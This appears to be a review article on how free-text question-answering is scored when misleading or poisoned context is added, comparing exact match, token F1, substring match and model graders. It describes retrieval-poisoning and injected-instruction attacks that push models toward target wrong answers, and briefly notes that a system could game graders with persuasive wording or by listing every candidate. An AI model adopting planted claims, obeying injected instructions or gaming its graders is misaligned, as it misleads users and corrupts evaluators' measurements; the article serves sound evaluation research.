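# Scoring free-text answers under adversarial context: exact match and model graders compared

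## What is being scored, and what are the scoring rules?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most current systems rely on a large language model (LLM), and many add text to the model's input before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches this text from a document collection. The context is everything that accompanies the question, including any fetched passages. It can be wrong, for example because someone edited a web page to mislead readers or a clinician copied an old diagnostic error from one note to the next. In a robustness test, testers deliberately put false or misleading text into the context and count how many answers stay correct.

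Scoring an answer is easy when the system picks an option from a list. It is harder when the system writes a sentence, because a correct answer can take many forms and a wrong one can contain the right words. Testers then need a scoring rule, and the robustness they report depends partly on which rule they choose.

### The parts of a test

A test might ask, "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" The reference answer, which the test treats as correct, is "vitamin C". The testers also choose a target answer, a wrong answer they try to elicit, such as "vitamin D". To do this, they add a passage to the context stating that scurvy results from a lack of vitamin D. The system answers in free text, and the scoring rule turns that text into a mark.

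Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, reviewed 63 papers and found 87 datasets, which store questions with a context and an expected answer. One class of these datasets adds misleading context to test whether a system detects it. The idea of a target answer, the wrong answer an attacker wants the system to give, comes from security research. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, used questions such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with the target "Tim Cook". They had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer for each of 100 questions per dataset, then checked by hand that none was true. They used only questions with one specific factual answer so that they could count the results.

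Adversarial context, meaning text that someone wrote or chose to lead the system to a wrong answer, comes in several kinds:

- A false passage makes an untrue claim in the manner of an ordinary source, like the one blaming vitamin D.
- An injected instruction is a command hidden in the context, telling the model which answer to output. Zou and colleagues treat this as a separate attack, since it works through the model's habit of following instructions and needs no false knowledge.
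- A misleading premise sits in the user's own question: "Since scurvy comes from too little vitamin D, how much sun do I need?" A good answer has to correct the premise, so a two-word reference answer no longer covers what the scorer should look for.

Misleading text can also be true. For example, a passage saying that a lack of vitamin D causes rickets is accurate, but it can mislead when the question is about another disease. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls such text out-of-scope and compares it with false text pushing the same wrong answer. When six open-weight models had answered questions correctly without context, the out-of-scope text moved them to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false text did so in 75.4%.

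How often a false text misleads a model depends heavily on its form. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 5.2% of the time with no added sentence, 21.5% when the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim, and 48.6% when it merely asserted that the false option was correct. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of text was added.

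### String matching

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer after normalisation. The usual normalisation converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces (*BOS Summary*, 2026). Exact match became standard with *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about reading passages. Every answer in *SQuAD* is a stretch of text from the passage, so a strict comparison made sense. The team also collected at least two further answers for each test question so that a system could match any of them.

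After normalisation, "Vitamin C." becomes "vitamin c" and matches the reference answer, but "A lack of ascorbic acid" becomes "lack of ascorbic acid" and scores zero, although ascorbic acid is the chemical name of vitamin C. Because normalisation removes articles, it would also reduce a reference answer of "vitamin A" to "vitamin".

Researchers knew early that exact match was crude. *Quasar* (2017), another question collection, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference had "zero", but argues that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the scoring errors affect all the systems or conditions being compared about equally, which is a bigger assumption when one set of answers comes from clean context and the other from context under attack. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, would keep exact match for answers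 with one canonical form, and would settle the normalisation rules before seeing the model's mistakes.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. A token here is simply a word left over after normalisation. Precision P is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

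with F1 set to 0 when no token overlaps. If there are several reference answers, the best score counts. The sentence "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C" has seven tokens after normalisation, two of which appear in the reference, so P = 2/7, R = 1 and F1 is about 0.44. The wrong answer "vitamin D" shares one token of two with the reference and gets 0.5. So a wrong answer outscores a full and correct sentence, because the word that carries all the information is one letter long.

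Substring match checks only whether a given string appears somewhere in the answer. Zou and colleagues chose it over exact match because exact match treats "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They searched for the target answer, which measures the attack's success, but the same rule can measure correctness if the tester searches for the reference answer. Either search counts any mention of the string, whether or not the answer presents the claim as true.

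### Model graders

A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that marks the answer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C),

where x is the material to be marked, C is the surrounding prompt with its instructions, ⊕ is the act of combining them, P is the grading model and E is the resulting verdict. The formula is very general, and most of what matters is in C.

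The grader's prompt may or may not include a reference answer. For a question about the cause of scurvy, a grader given the reference "vitamin C" only has to judge whether "a lack of ascorbic acid" means the same thing. Without the reference, the grader has to supply the cause itself, and it may get the same facts wrong as the tested system. Brehme and colleagues describe a common design in which the grader also receives the retrieved passages. In a robustness test, this design puts the false passage in the grader's input.

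A grader can score one answer at a time or compare two. Gu and colleagues report that model graders agree with humans more closely when comparing pairs than when scoring single answers. But pairwise verdicts don't show what share of answers are correct, because a wrong answer can win against another wrong answer. A four-option format, which also lets the grader call both answers good or both bad, partly fixes this.

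Graders also differ in the scales they use. Some return yes or no, while others return a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, which testers can convert to accuracy only by choosing a cut-off. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, uses four labels for short factual answers: correct, incorrect, not attempted, and unknown, which means the grader cannot determine whether the answer and reference agree. The "not attempted" label separates abstention, where the system declines to answer, from error. Each answer is graded three times, and the grades are averaged.

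Finally, the grader can judge the answer as a whole or use a rubric, a list of points to check. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and does not contradict them, common knowledge or the image. One response gave the correct name of a Mexican locomotive but the wrong year of introduction. Those were the two essential facts, so the response failed. A rubric for a question about scurvy might require the answer to name vitamin C or ascorbic acid and not to give a lack of vitamin D as the cause.

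The table compares the scoring rules. The last column shows the verdict a competent grader with the reference answer should return, but real graders make errors and have biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Both substring columns ignore case.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains "vitamin C" | Contains "vitamin D" | Grader with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vitamin C." | 1 | 1.00 | yes | no | correct |
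| "a lack of ascorbic acid" | 0 | 0.00 | no | no | correct |
| "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C." | 0 | 0.44 | yes | no | correct |
| "Vitamin D" | 0 | 0.50 | no | yes | incorrect |

Testers can combine the methods. Brehme and colleagues found studies that apply exact match first and query a model only if the answer doesn't match. This approach would mark the ascorbic acid answer correct, but would require one extra query.

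### Two meanings of "correct"

So far, "correct" has meant true in the world. Some tests instead use it to mean faithful to the supplied text, and the same answer can be correct under one definition and incorrect under the other.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) has about a thousand school science questions built around passages that support false claims, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, and an answer counts as correct if it mentions what the passage supports, so in the scurvy example "vitamin D" is marked correct and "vitamin C" is marked wrong. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with one context that contains the needed information and one that lacks it. The model should abstain when the information is missing. If it gives the true answer from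 memory instead, that counts as a fault called internal knowledge leakage.

Faithfulness to the context matters when a user needs to know what a document says. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about termination, for example, needs the contract's wording, whatever is usual elsewhere. Wang and colleagues object that following the context helps only if it is true and applies to the question, and they score every answer against the true one even when the context supports another. They sort answers into gold (the true answer), lure (the target answer), abstain and other, and keep all four in the denominator so that a model can't look more accurate just by abstaining more. When they told models to use only applicable context and to abstain otherwise, the models roughly halved their errors on out-of-scope text, but mainly by abstaining far more often.

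Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that improving a model's factuality can make it less faithful to context. A test like FaithEval's false passages rewards faithfulness to context, so a high score is not evidence that a model is robust to false text. If anything, it suggests the model is less robust.

### Measures of robustness

Accuracy under attack is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly with adversarial context present. Clean accuracy is the share it answers correctly without that context, and the accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. In the medical test by Linzmayer and Elhadad, GPT-5.4 had a clean accuracy of 78.1% and scored 65.3% when a fabricated clinical claim accompanied the question, a drop of 12.8 points.

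Attack success rate has no single definition. Linzmayer and Elhadad give two, both restricted to the set of questions that the model answers correctly when the context is clean:

attack success rate = questions in the set now answered wrongly / questions in the set

targeted attack success rate = questions in the set now answered with the target answer / questions in the set

GPT-5.4's results were 19.3% and 16.6%. The gap could be much wider in a free-text test. A system might answer the scurvy question correctly at first and later reply "I cannot tell". If the tester counts abstention as wrong, that reply raises the right-to-wrong rate but not the targeted rate.

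Neither rate can be calculated from the accuracy drop alone. GPT-5.4 answered 6,735 questions correctly without the false claim, and 19.3% of those answers, about 1,300, became wrong when it was added. The number of correct answers across all 8,627 questions fell by only about 1,100, so about 200 answers must have changed from wrong to right despite the false claim. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this by asking a smaller model, R1-14B, questions it had already answered correctly, again with no misleading text. It answered 20.5% of them wrongly, which could be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Only 5.2% of the repeat answers matched the target answer. The targeted rate is therefore less affected by chance, but it doesn't count other wrong answers that the attack causes.

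The denominator for attack success also varies between studies. Zou and colleagues divide by all target questions, including those the system got wrong before any attack, which is how they could report a success rate of 97% on questions where clean accuracy was 70%. *JevBreak* (2026), an attack study with 240 test records, divides by the records each model first answers correctly, so the denominator differs between models. Its accuracy under attack always uses all 240 records. It also lets the adversary try every wrong answer in turn and counts a record as defended only if none of them succeeds, a much stricter standard than withstanding a single false passage.

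Each of these numbers depends on a decision about what an answer says. *ToxicRAG* (2026) defines success as a semantic judgement that the answer adopts the target claim, while Zou and colleagues look for a substring. The two rules could give different success rates for the same system under the same attack.

### Measuring the grader

A grader can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is more common. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Cheng and colleagues report both for the part of their grader that checks for contradictions, calling them positive and negative recall. That part passed 82.3% of the responses that people had found free of contradiction and failed 78.3% of those in which people had found one.

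Often nobody knows the truth for certain, and the best available check is whether two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them when nearly all answers are correct, because two people who passed almost everything without reading would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each rater handed out the same proportion of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

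Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers correct and agree on 84. They would both say "correct" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had marked 50 answers correct, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on unbalanced data. Linzmayer and Elhadad report 97% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.94 between a model's labels and a person's on 100 items. They also report a related statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa's chance term is unstable when one class dominates. For the two raters above, AC1 is about 0.80, much higher than their kappa. The raw counts are clearer than either coefficient. The raters agreed that 82 answers were correct and that 2 were wrong, and they split on the other 16.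 If one rater is a doctor whose marks we take as true and the other is a model grader, the grader's sensitivity is 82/90, or 91%, and its specificity is 2/10. The grader therefore passes eight of the ten wrong answers that a robustness test is meant to find.

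## How well does each scoring rule match human graders on ordinary questions?

On ordinary questions, where nobody has planted misleading text, a model grader that sees a reference answer usually agrees with people much better than exact match does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on four reading-comprehension datasets, which supply a passage with each question. Eight open-weight models answered the questions, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers by hand. The team calculated the Pearson correlation between the human marks and each scoring rule's marks. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks always agree, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.

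| Scoring rule | Mean correlation with human marks | Range across the answering models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Token F1, counted as correct from 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Grader: Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Grader: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Grader: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

The study's headline figure of 0.85 is for the best of the three graders. The exact match row leaves out one of the eight models because none of its sampled answers matched a reference exactly, and a correlation is undefined when every answer gets the same mark. That model often added something harmless to a number, such as the word "years".

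The low correlation for exact match can mean that it misses most correct answers, even if the answers it does pass are reliable. For example, if people pass 90 of 100 answers and exact match passes only 10 of those 90, the correlation is just 0.11.

### How the verdict on graders changed

By 2023, researchers knew that exact match underrated language models, but they also had doubts about model graders. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, marked the answers of 12 systems to 301 factual questions. Without worked examples, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human marks. Ten older systems, which mostly gave short answers, gained only 13 to 22 points from human marking. InstructGPT therefore ranked last by exact match but level with the fourth-placed system by human marks.

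InstructGPT's grading had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ordering, compared with 0.23 for exact match. But it often accepted long answers that were wrong. People had marked 86 of InstructGPT's own answers wrong, and 47 of those contained claims that no source supported. InstructGPT passed 30 of the 47 when it graded them. GPT-4 passed only 9, but Kamalloo and colleagues still concluded that nothing could replace human evaluation.

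In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested graders on trivia questions, where people rarely disagree about what is correct. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled marks. Individual people scored 0.96 against the human majority. The best model grader, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.88 against human marks, while substring match scored 0.64 and exact match scored about 0.32. Even the best model graders gave some systems scores up to 5 points away from the human scores.

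Substring match nevertheless ranked the nine tested systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Exact match had reached only 0.23 a year earlier, but in a different test. Substring match tolerates full sentences, and Thakur and colleagues had asked the chat models for succinct answers. Their systems also ranged from small models to GPT-4 Turbo, which made the order easier to get right. A tester who only wants to know which system is better may not need an accurate score for each.

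Later work found that giving a grader the reference answer can matter more than the grader's size. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with and without a reference answer. The first comparison used hard mathematics problems, where a program can determine the true marks by checking whether two expressions are equivalent. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a Scott's pi of 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference.

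Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from two sets of difficult exam questions and marked the free-text answers by hand. Recent large models that graded against a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. When frontier models graded without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. The team argues that grading against a reference became good enough only with recent models, which would explain why earlier studies judged model graders more harshly.

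We can learn little from their result about questions with several good answers, though, because they kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions. Grading against a reference isn't always easier, either. If a question asks for any graph containing a cycle, looking for the cycle is simpler than comparing the graph with a reference graph.

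Newer checks mostly report agreement above 90%:

- *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol with three human annotators and found 90% to 93% agreement, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88.
- *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, found that Qwen3-32B gave the human verdict on 92.7% of 300 answers.
- *SciEGQA* (2025), which asks about scientific documents, took a majority vote among several graders. The vote matched the human verdict on 184 of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.80.
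- *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement on factual questions, but with a single human annotator.

These samples are small. If a grader agrees with people on 92% of 200 answers, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. The agreement rate also doesn't determine how far off the final score is. A grader that disagrees with people on 8% of answers shifts the score by 8 points if it always errs in the same direction, but not at all if its errors cancel out. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the grader judged a higher share of answers complete than people did for all four models, but the difference averaged only 1.4 points, and the grader ranked the models in the same order.

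### Which way each rule errs

Exact match errs almost entirely by rejecting correct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 correct answers that it had rejected. Half gave the reference answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list or allow many answers, and the reference was incomplete. In 15%, the answer was more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". Another 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. One reference named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, when the answer should have been Mestizos. Wrong references are also the main reason exact match can accept a wrong answer.

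Substring match accepts a correct answer inside a longer sentence, but only if the answer contains the reference's exact wording. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses the reference "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which substring match will not find in "the FBI". Date formats cause a similar problem. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference is "8 September 2010" and the answer contains "September 8, 2010".

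Substring match can also pass wrong answers, since it accepts any mention of the string, even "2" inside "12". This seems to be rare on ordinary questions. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had systems produce 7,500 answers and found only 11 that substring match had wrongly passed. (They call the rule "exact match", but it looks for the reference anywhere in the answer.) The rule's kappa with the human majority was still only 0.28 to 0.61, because it rejected so many correct answers. False passes were rare probably because a system with clean context is unlikely to mention the reference answer without giving it as its own, though misleading context can change that.

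Model graders sometimes pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. They spot wrong names much more reliably than incomplete answers. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo marked wrong 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. For example, one vague answer to a question about the five Tudor monarchs gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their regnal numbers. Some weaker graders marked "Yes" and "Sure" as correct answers to trivia questions.

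To estimate leniency, the team assumed that a grader judges some answers correctly and guesses on the rest, then calculated how often it passes an answer when guessing. An unbiased guesser would pass half. Most of the graders leaned towards passing, with estimates of 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 90% for Llama 3 70B, but the estimate for JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained specifically for grading, was 19%.

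Ho and colleagues found that model graders were lenient mainly on questions about someone's job. On these, the correlation between their best grader and human graders fell to 0.35, compared with 0.90 for questions about numbers. The grader accepted "hip hop artist" for a man whom the reference described as a professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. Other graders are too strict. Badshah and Sajjad found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B often rejected valid answers whose phrasing or level of detail differed from the reference. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that a small Qwen3 model differed from a much larger one by only 1.4% in accuracy on average, mostly because the small model rejected less obvious rewordings.

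The choice of grader can change a model's score substantially. On one of the four datasets in the study by Ho and colleagues, the same answers from a small model scored 58% with Qwen as grader and 81% with Llama.

The grading prompt also matters because it defines what counts as correct. The prompt in *SciEGQA* tells the grader to reject answers that omit required information. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lists "subset/superset equivalence" among its conditions for a correct answer. A grader correctly following the first prompt could reject the wrestler's incomplete job description, while one correctly following the second could accept it. More detailed instructions don't always help. Thakur and colleagues found that longer guidelines slightly improved their best graders but made the weaker ones agree less with people.

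### Format shift

Since exact match rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, its score depends on how a system writes as well as on what it knows. If the rule never passes a wrong answer, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of correct answers in a form the rule accepts.

Under exact match, a system that is right on 80% of questions and writes 95% of its correct answers in the accepted form scores 76%. If further training makes it wordier and that share drops to 60%, it scores 48%, although it is right as often as before. This is format shift, in which a change in style looks like a change in ability.

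In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) checked whether fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples, had damaged a model's general abilities. They compared a model grader with strict matching, which looks for an answer line in a fixed format. Before fine-tuning, the two methods agreed within 2 points on benchmarks where the model wrote clean answer lines. After fine-tuning, the strict scores fell by 5 to 40 points on several benchmarks. The team attributes the fall to format and reports that the grader's scores stayed stable.

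Their full results only partly support this. On a set of science questions, the grader's score for the larger of their two models barely changed after harmless fine-tuning, from 91.8% to 91.0%, but the smaller model's score fell from 88.7% to 63.3%. Fine-tuning may have made the smaller model's answers worse, or it may have changed their style in a way that made the grader less accurate. Human marks on a sample of the answers could show which.

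Format shift also distorts comparisons between models. On HotpotQA, one of the datasets used by Ho and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% and Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4% under exact match, a gap of 49 points. Under the best grader in that study, they scored 84.6% and 88.7%, a gap of 4 points.

In a robustness test, exact match may also record a loss of accuracy that never happened if the misleading text makes the system hedge or explain more. Grading some of the rejected answers by hand, from both the clean and the attacked condition, can check for this. If exact match rejects a larger share of the correct answers in the attacked condition than in the clean one, part of the measured drop comes from style.

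### Where string matching is still the better rule

String matching gives the same result every time, on any computer, and a reader can see exactly why an answer failed. A model grader that runs on a company's servers may change or disappear. Chandak and colleagues answer that testers can now avoid much of this problem by using open-weight graders and switching off random sampling. They also found that grading adds little to the cost of generating the answers, so although string matching is still cheaper, cost is no longer a strong reason to choose it.

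A more lasting advantage of string comparison is that an answer can't earn credit through persuasive wording, which can influence a model grader. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a system could game their graders, for instance by giving vague or multiple answers, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard. A system can game substring match by listing every candidate, since the list will contain the right answer, but exact match would reject the list.

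If the reference answers are right, the exact-match score is a lower limit on the system's accuracy on the tested questions. A model grader's score could be too high or too low, and only a comparison with human marks will show which.

Comparisons with human graders may not exist for less common languages. In *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) tested models in Indonesian and 19 local languages of Indonesia. Substring match and a Gemini grader showed similar trends, but the researchers question whether the grader is reliable in languages with little training data. They had no human marks to compare with, so the similar trends don't settle the question.

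String matching, or another fixed rule, is better when a correct answer has one form or a program can convert its variants into one. This covers option letters, yes-or-no answers, identification codes, and dates or numbers in a format the question specifies. For mathematical expressions, a program that checks equivalence is better than comparing characters. Pallakonda and colleagues kept fixed checks for competition mathematics and programming tasks but used a model grader for most other benchmarks, including simpler mathematics problems. Names with many variants, lists and explanations need a model grader or a person.

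Testers can also apply exact match first and send only the answers that fail it to a model grader. Ho and colleagues got nearly the same scores this way as when they sent the grader every answer. The easy cases still get a transparent rule, and people have fewer of the grader's verdicts to check.

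## How does misleading context make string matching miscount?

Misleading context introduces a false claim that a system may discuss in its answer. If a passage says that a lack of vitamin D causes scurvy, a system that rejects this claim may still mention vitamin D to explain why it is wrong, and one that accepts it may mention vitamin C only to dismiss it. String matching detects these names but not whether the answer presents a claim as true.

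The table scores five possible answers to the scurvy question, with "vitamin C" as the reference answer and "vitamin D" as the target.

| Answer | Exact match | Contains "vitamin C" | Contains "vitamin D" | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vitamin C." | correct | yes | no | correct |
| "Too little ascorbic acid." | incorrect | no | no | correct |
| "One source blames vitamin D, but scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C." | incorrect | yes | yes | correct, rejects the target |
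| "Many people blame a lack of vitamin C, but the real cause is a lack of vitamin D." | incorrect | yes | yes | incorrect, endorses the target |
| "The sources disagree, so I cannot tell." | incorrect | no | no | abstention |

Each of the three string rules gives the same mark to the answer that rejects the false passage and the answer that accepts it. Each also gives the same mark to the ascorbic acid answer and the abstention. Combining the rules therefore wouldn't distinguish the answers in either pair.

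Exact match counts one correct answer, but the reader counts three. The search for "vitamin D" counts two successful attacks, but the reader counts only one. The search for "vitamin C" gives the correct total of three, but only because it marks the deceived answer as correct and the ascorbic acid answer as wrong.

Some studies define accuracy as the share of answers that contain the correct answer, and attack success rate as the share that contain the target. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) does this, and calls the test "exact match" although it is a substring match. On the five scurvy answers, these definitions give 60% accuracy and 40% attack success. The two figures add up to 100%, even though two answers are counted in both and two in neither.

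### Mention without endorsement

Zou and colleagues documented an early case when they checked their substring results by hand. GPT-4 was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, and the attack's target answer was "John Williams". GPT-4 replied that Williams wrote it in an alternate universe, but that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. The false passage had mentioned an alternate universe, so GPT-4 reported the passage accurately and still answered correctly. The substring rule counted the reply as a successful attack because it contained the target.

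Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how often this happens when a defence is switched on. They adapted TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. On 100 questions, each attacked with one false passage, the target appeared in 60 answers both with and without the defence. With the defence on, it disappeared from 20 answers and appeared in 20 others.

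Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers. They confirmed that 16 of the 20 disappearances were real, meaning the system had endorsed the target before and no longer did. Only 6 of the 20 new appearances were real. In the other 14, the system named the target while questioning or rejecting the false passage.

Longer answers give a search more text in which to find the target. With the TrustRAG defence, the median answer to a separate set of clean questions was about 170 words long. A software fault in the same study shows how much length can matter. An early version of the software for another defence saved only the first line of each final answer, and the search found the target in 23 of 100 answers. When the researchers recovered the full text of the same answers from the logs, the search found the target in 60. With five false passages per question, the count rose from 26 to 91.

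Sometimes the question itself contains the target. One question used by Zou and colleagues asks which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers, and the target is "Henry Roth". The answer "Childers, not Henry Roth" is correct, but string matching counts it as a successful attack. Questions like this may explain why Dahal and Xiong found the target in 17 of 100 answers on this dataset with no false passage present, compared with 2 of 100 on another. With the TrustRAG defence on, the count rose from 17 to 29. Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes, but running the target search on clean answers is an easy way to measure how often it finds a match without an attack.

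Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, uses a stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the target and does not give the correct answer. Korn uses a language model to judge both conditions. A tester who used two string searches instead would score the John Williams answer correctly, but would not count the deceived scurvy answer as a successful attack, because it names vitamin C in order to dismiss it. This mistake is more likely when the false passage also names the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested passages that call the correct answer outdated, and a deceived system may repeat that claim.

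Replacing the search with a model grader helps only if the grader is asked whether the response endorses the target answer. Zhang and colleagues asked their grader whether the response "contains" the target answer. A grader that took this literally would also count the John Williams answer as a success.

### Hedging between two answers

A system that is given conflicting passages may offer both answers. If it writes "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C or vitamin D", string matching finds both the reference answer and the target answer, so it counts the response as both correct and a successful attack.

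Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied several attackers who push different wrong answers to the same question. If the system replies that the CEO of OpenAI is "either Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg", the researchers credit both attackers. This is reasonable when both options are wrong, since the system has been misled either way, but harder to defend when one option is the reference answer.

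Korn gives hedging its own category, for answers that present both options without committing to either. Answers that lean towards one option while expressing doubt go into two other categories. Korn ranks hedging as safer than giving no answer, because the user at least sees the correct option along with a warning. Korn accepts that the opposite ranking is defensible in high-stakes settings, where users may act on any option they see.

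Whether hedged answers count as correct can affect one system's score far more than another's. Korn tested a system in which several copies of a model each read one document and then debate the answer. With clean context, this system hedged on 29.6% of questions and had an accuracy of 56.6%, which would rise to 86.2% if hedged answers counted as correct. Three other systems hardly ever hedged on clean context, so their accuracy of about 92% would barely change.

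### One string inside another

Substring match also fails when one answer string contains the other. If the question is which vitamin deficiency causes pernicious anaemia, the reference is "vitamin B12" and the target is "vitamin B1", a correct answer also scores as a successful attack because "vitamin B12" contains "vitamin B1". For a question about beriberi, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B1, the reference would be "vitamin B1" and the target could be "vitamin B12", so the wrong answer would score as correct.

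Requiring the match to cover whole words solves this case. It doesn't help with "hypertension" and "pulmonary hypertension", which are different diagnoses. Testers can catch such pairs before the test by checking whether any reference answer contains its target, or the reverse.

Very short target strings cause similar errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the target is "no", substring match finds it inside "I do not know", which is what their system is instructed to reply when it can't find an answer. For a question with the target "no", every such abstention would count as a successful attack, and a defence that made the system more cautious would seem to make it more vulnerable. Whole-word matching removes this error too, but would still find "no" in "there is no reliable source on this". Chen and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions altogether, though their reason was that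 they needed several plausible wrong answers per question.

The reference answer and the target can also overlap in meaning. If the target is an acceptable answer, a reply can count as both correct and a successful attack, and no scoring rule can resolve that. Korn had a language model with web search look for such targets and removed 229 questions, which left 921. Korn flagged but kept another 110 with partial overlap, such as list questions whose reference and target share items. Nobody checked the model's classifications by hand.

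### Paraphrased targets

Paraphrase makes attacks look less successful than they are, whereas the errors so far mostly make them look more successful. Zou and colleagues give the example of a question about how many seasons the series *From Dusk till Dawn* has, with the target "2". GPT-4 accepted the false passage and answered that there were "two seasons", but string matching counted the attack as a failure because the answer did not contain "2".

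*InceptionRAG* (2026) reduces this problem by accepting any paraphrase on a list prepared for each target. This works well for numbers, dates and names with a few common variants. For a question such as "What is DNA?", where the target would be a description, no list could cover the possible wordings. Chen and colleagues consider substring match inadequate for these questions and use GPT-3.5 to check the answers. Longer lists can also produce more false matches, since every added string can turn up in an answer that rejects the claim.

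Zhang and colleagues compared substring match with a hand check on questions from a web search engine. For an attack taken from Zou and colleagues, substring match found the target in 58% of answers, while the hand check found that the attack succeeded in 73%. Substring match therefore missed at least a fifth of the successes. For one of Zhang and colleagues' own attacks, the figures were 89% and 92%. The newer attack therefore led the older one by 31 points under substring match but only 19 points under the hand check.

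### Unrecognised refusals

Testers often search for phrases such as "I cannot answer" to separate abstentions from wrong answers. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) audited a search of this kind. The study looked at defences against memory poisoning, which protect the notes an AI agent stores from earlier conversations, and measured their downsides when nobody is attacking. Some of its questions asked about things the conversation didn't support, so the right response was to decline. The study used a pattern of refusal phrases to sort the answers into abstentions and failures.

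An outside annotator who didn't know which defence was in use then labelled 108 of the answers. The pattern's labels matched the annotator's on 91 of them (Cohen's kappa 0.68). All 56 answers that the pattern scored as abstentions were abstentions, but 17 of the 52 it scored as failures were refusals in wording it didn't cover. The pattern therefore overstated the number of failures by almost half, counting 52 where the annotator found 35.

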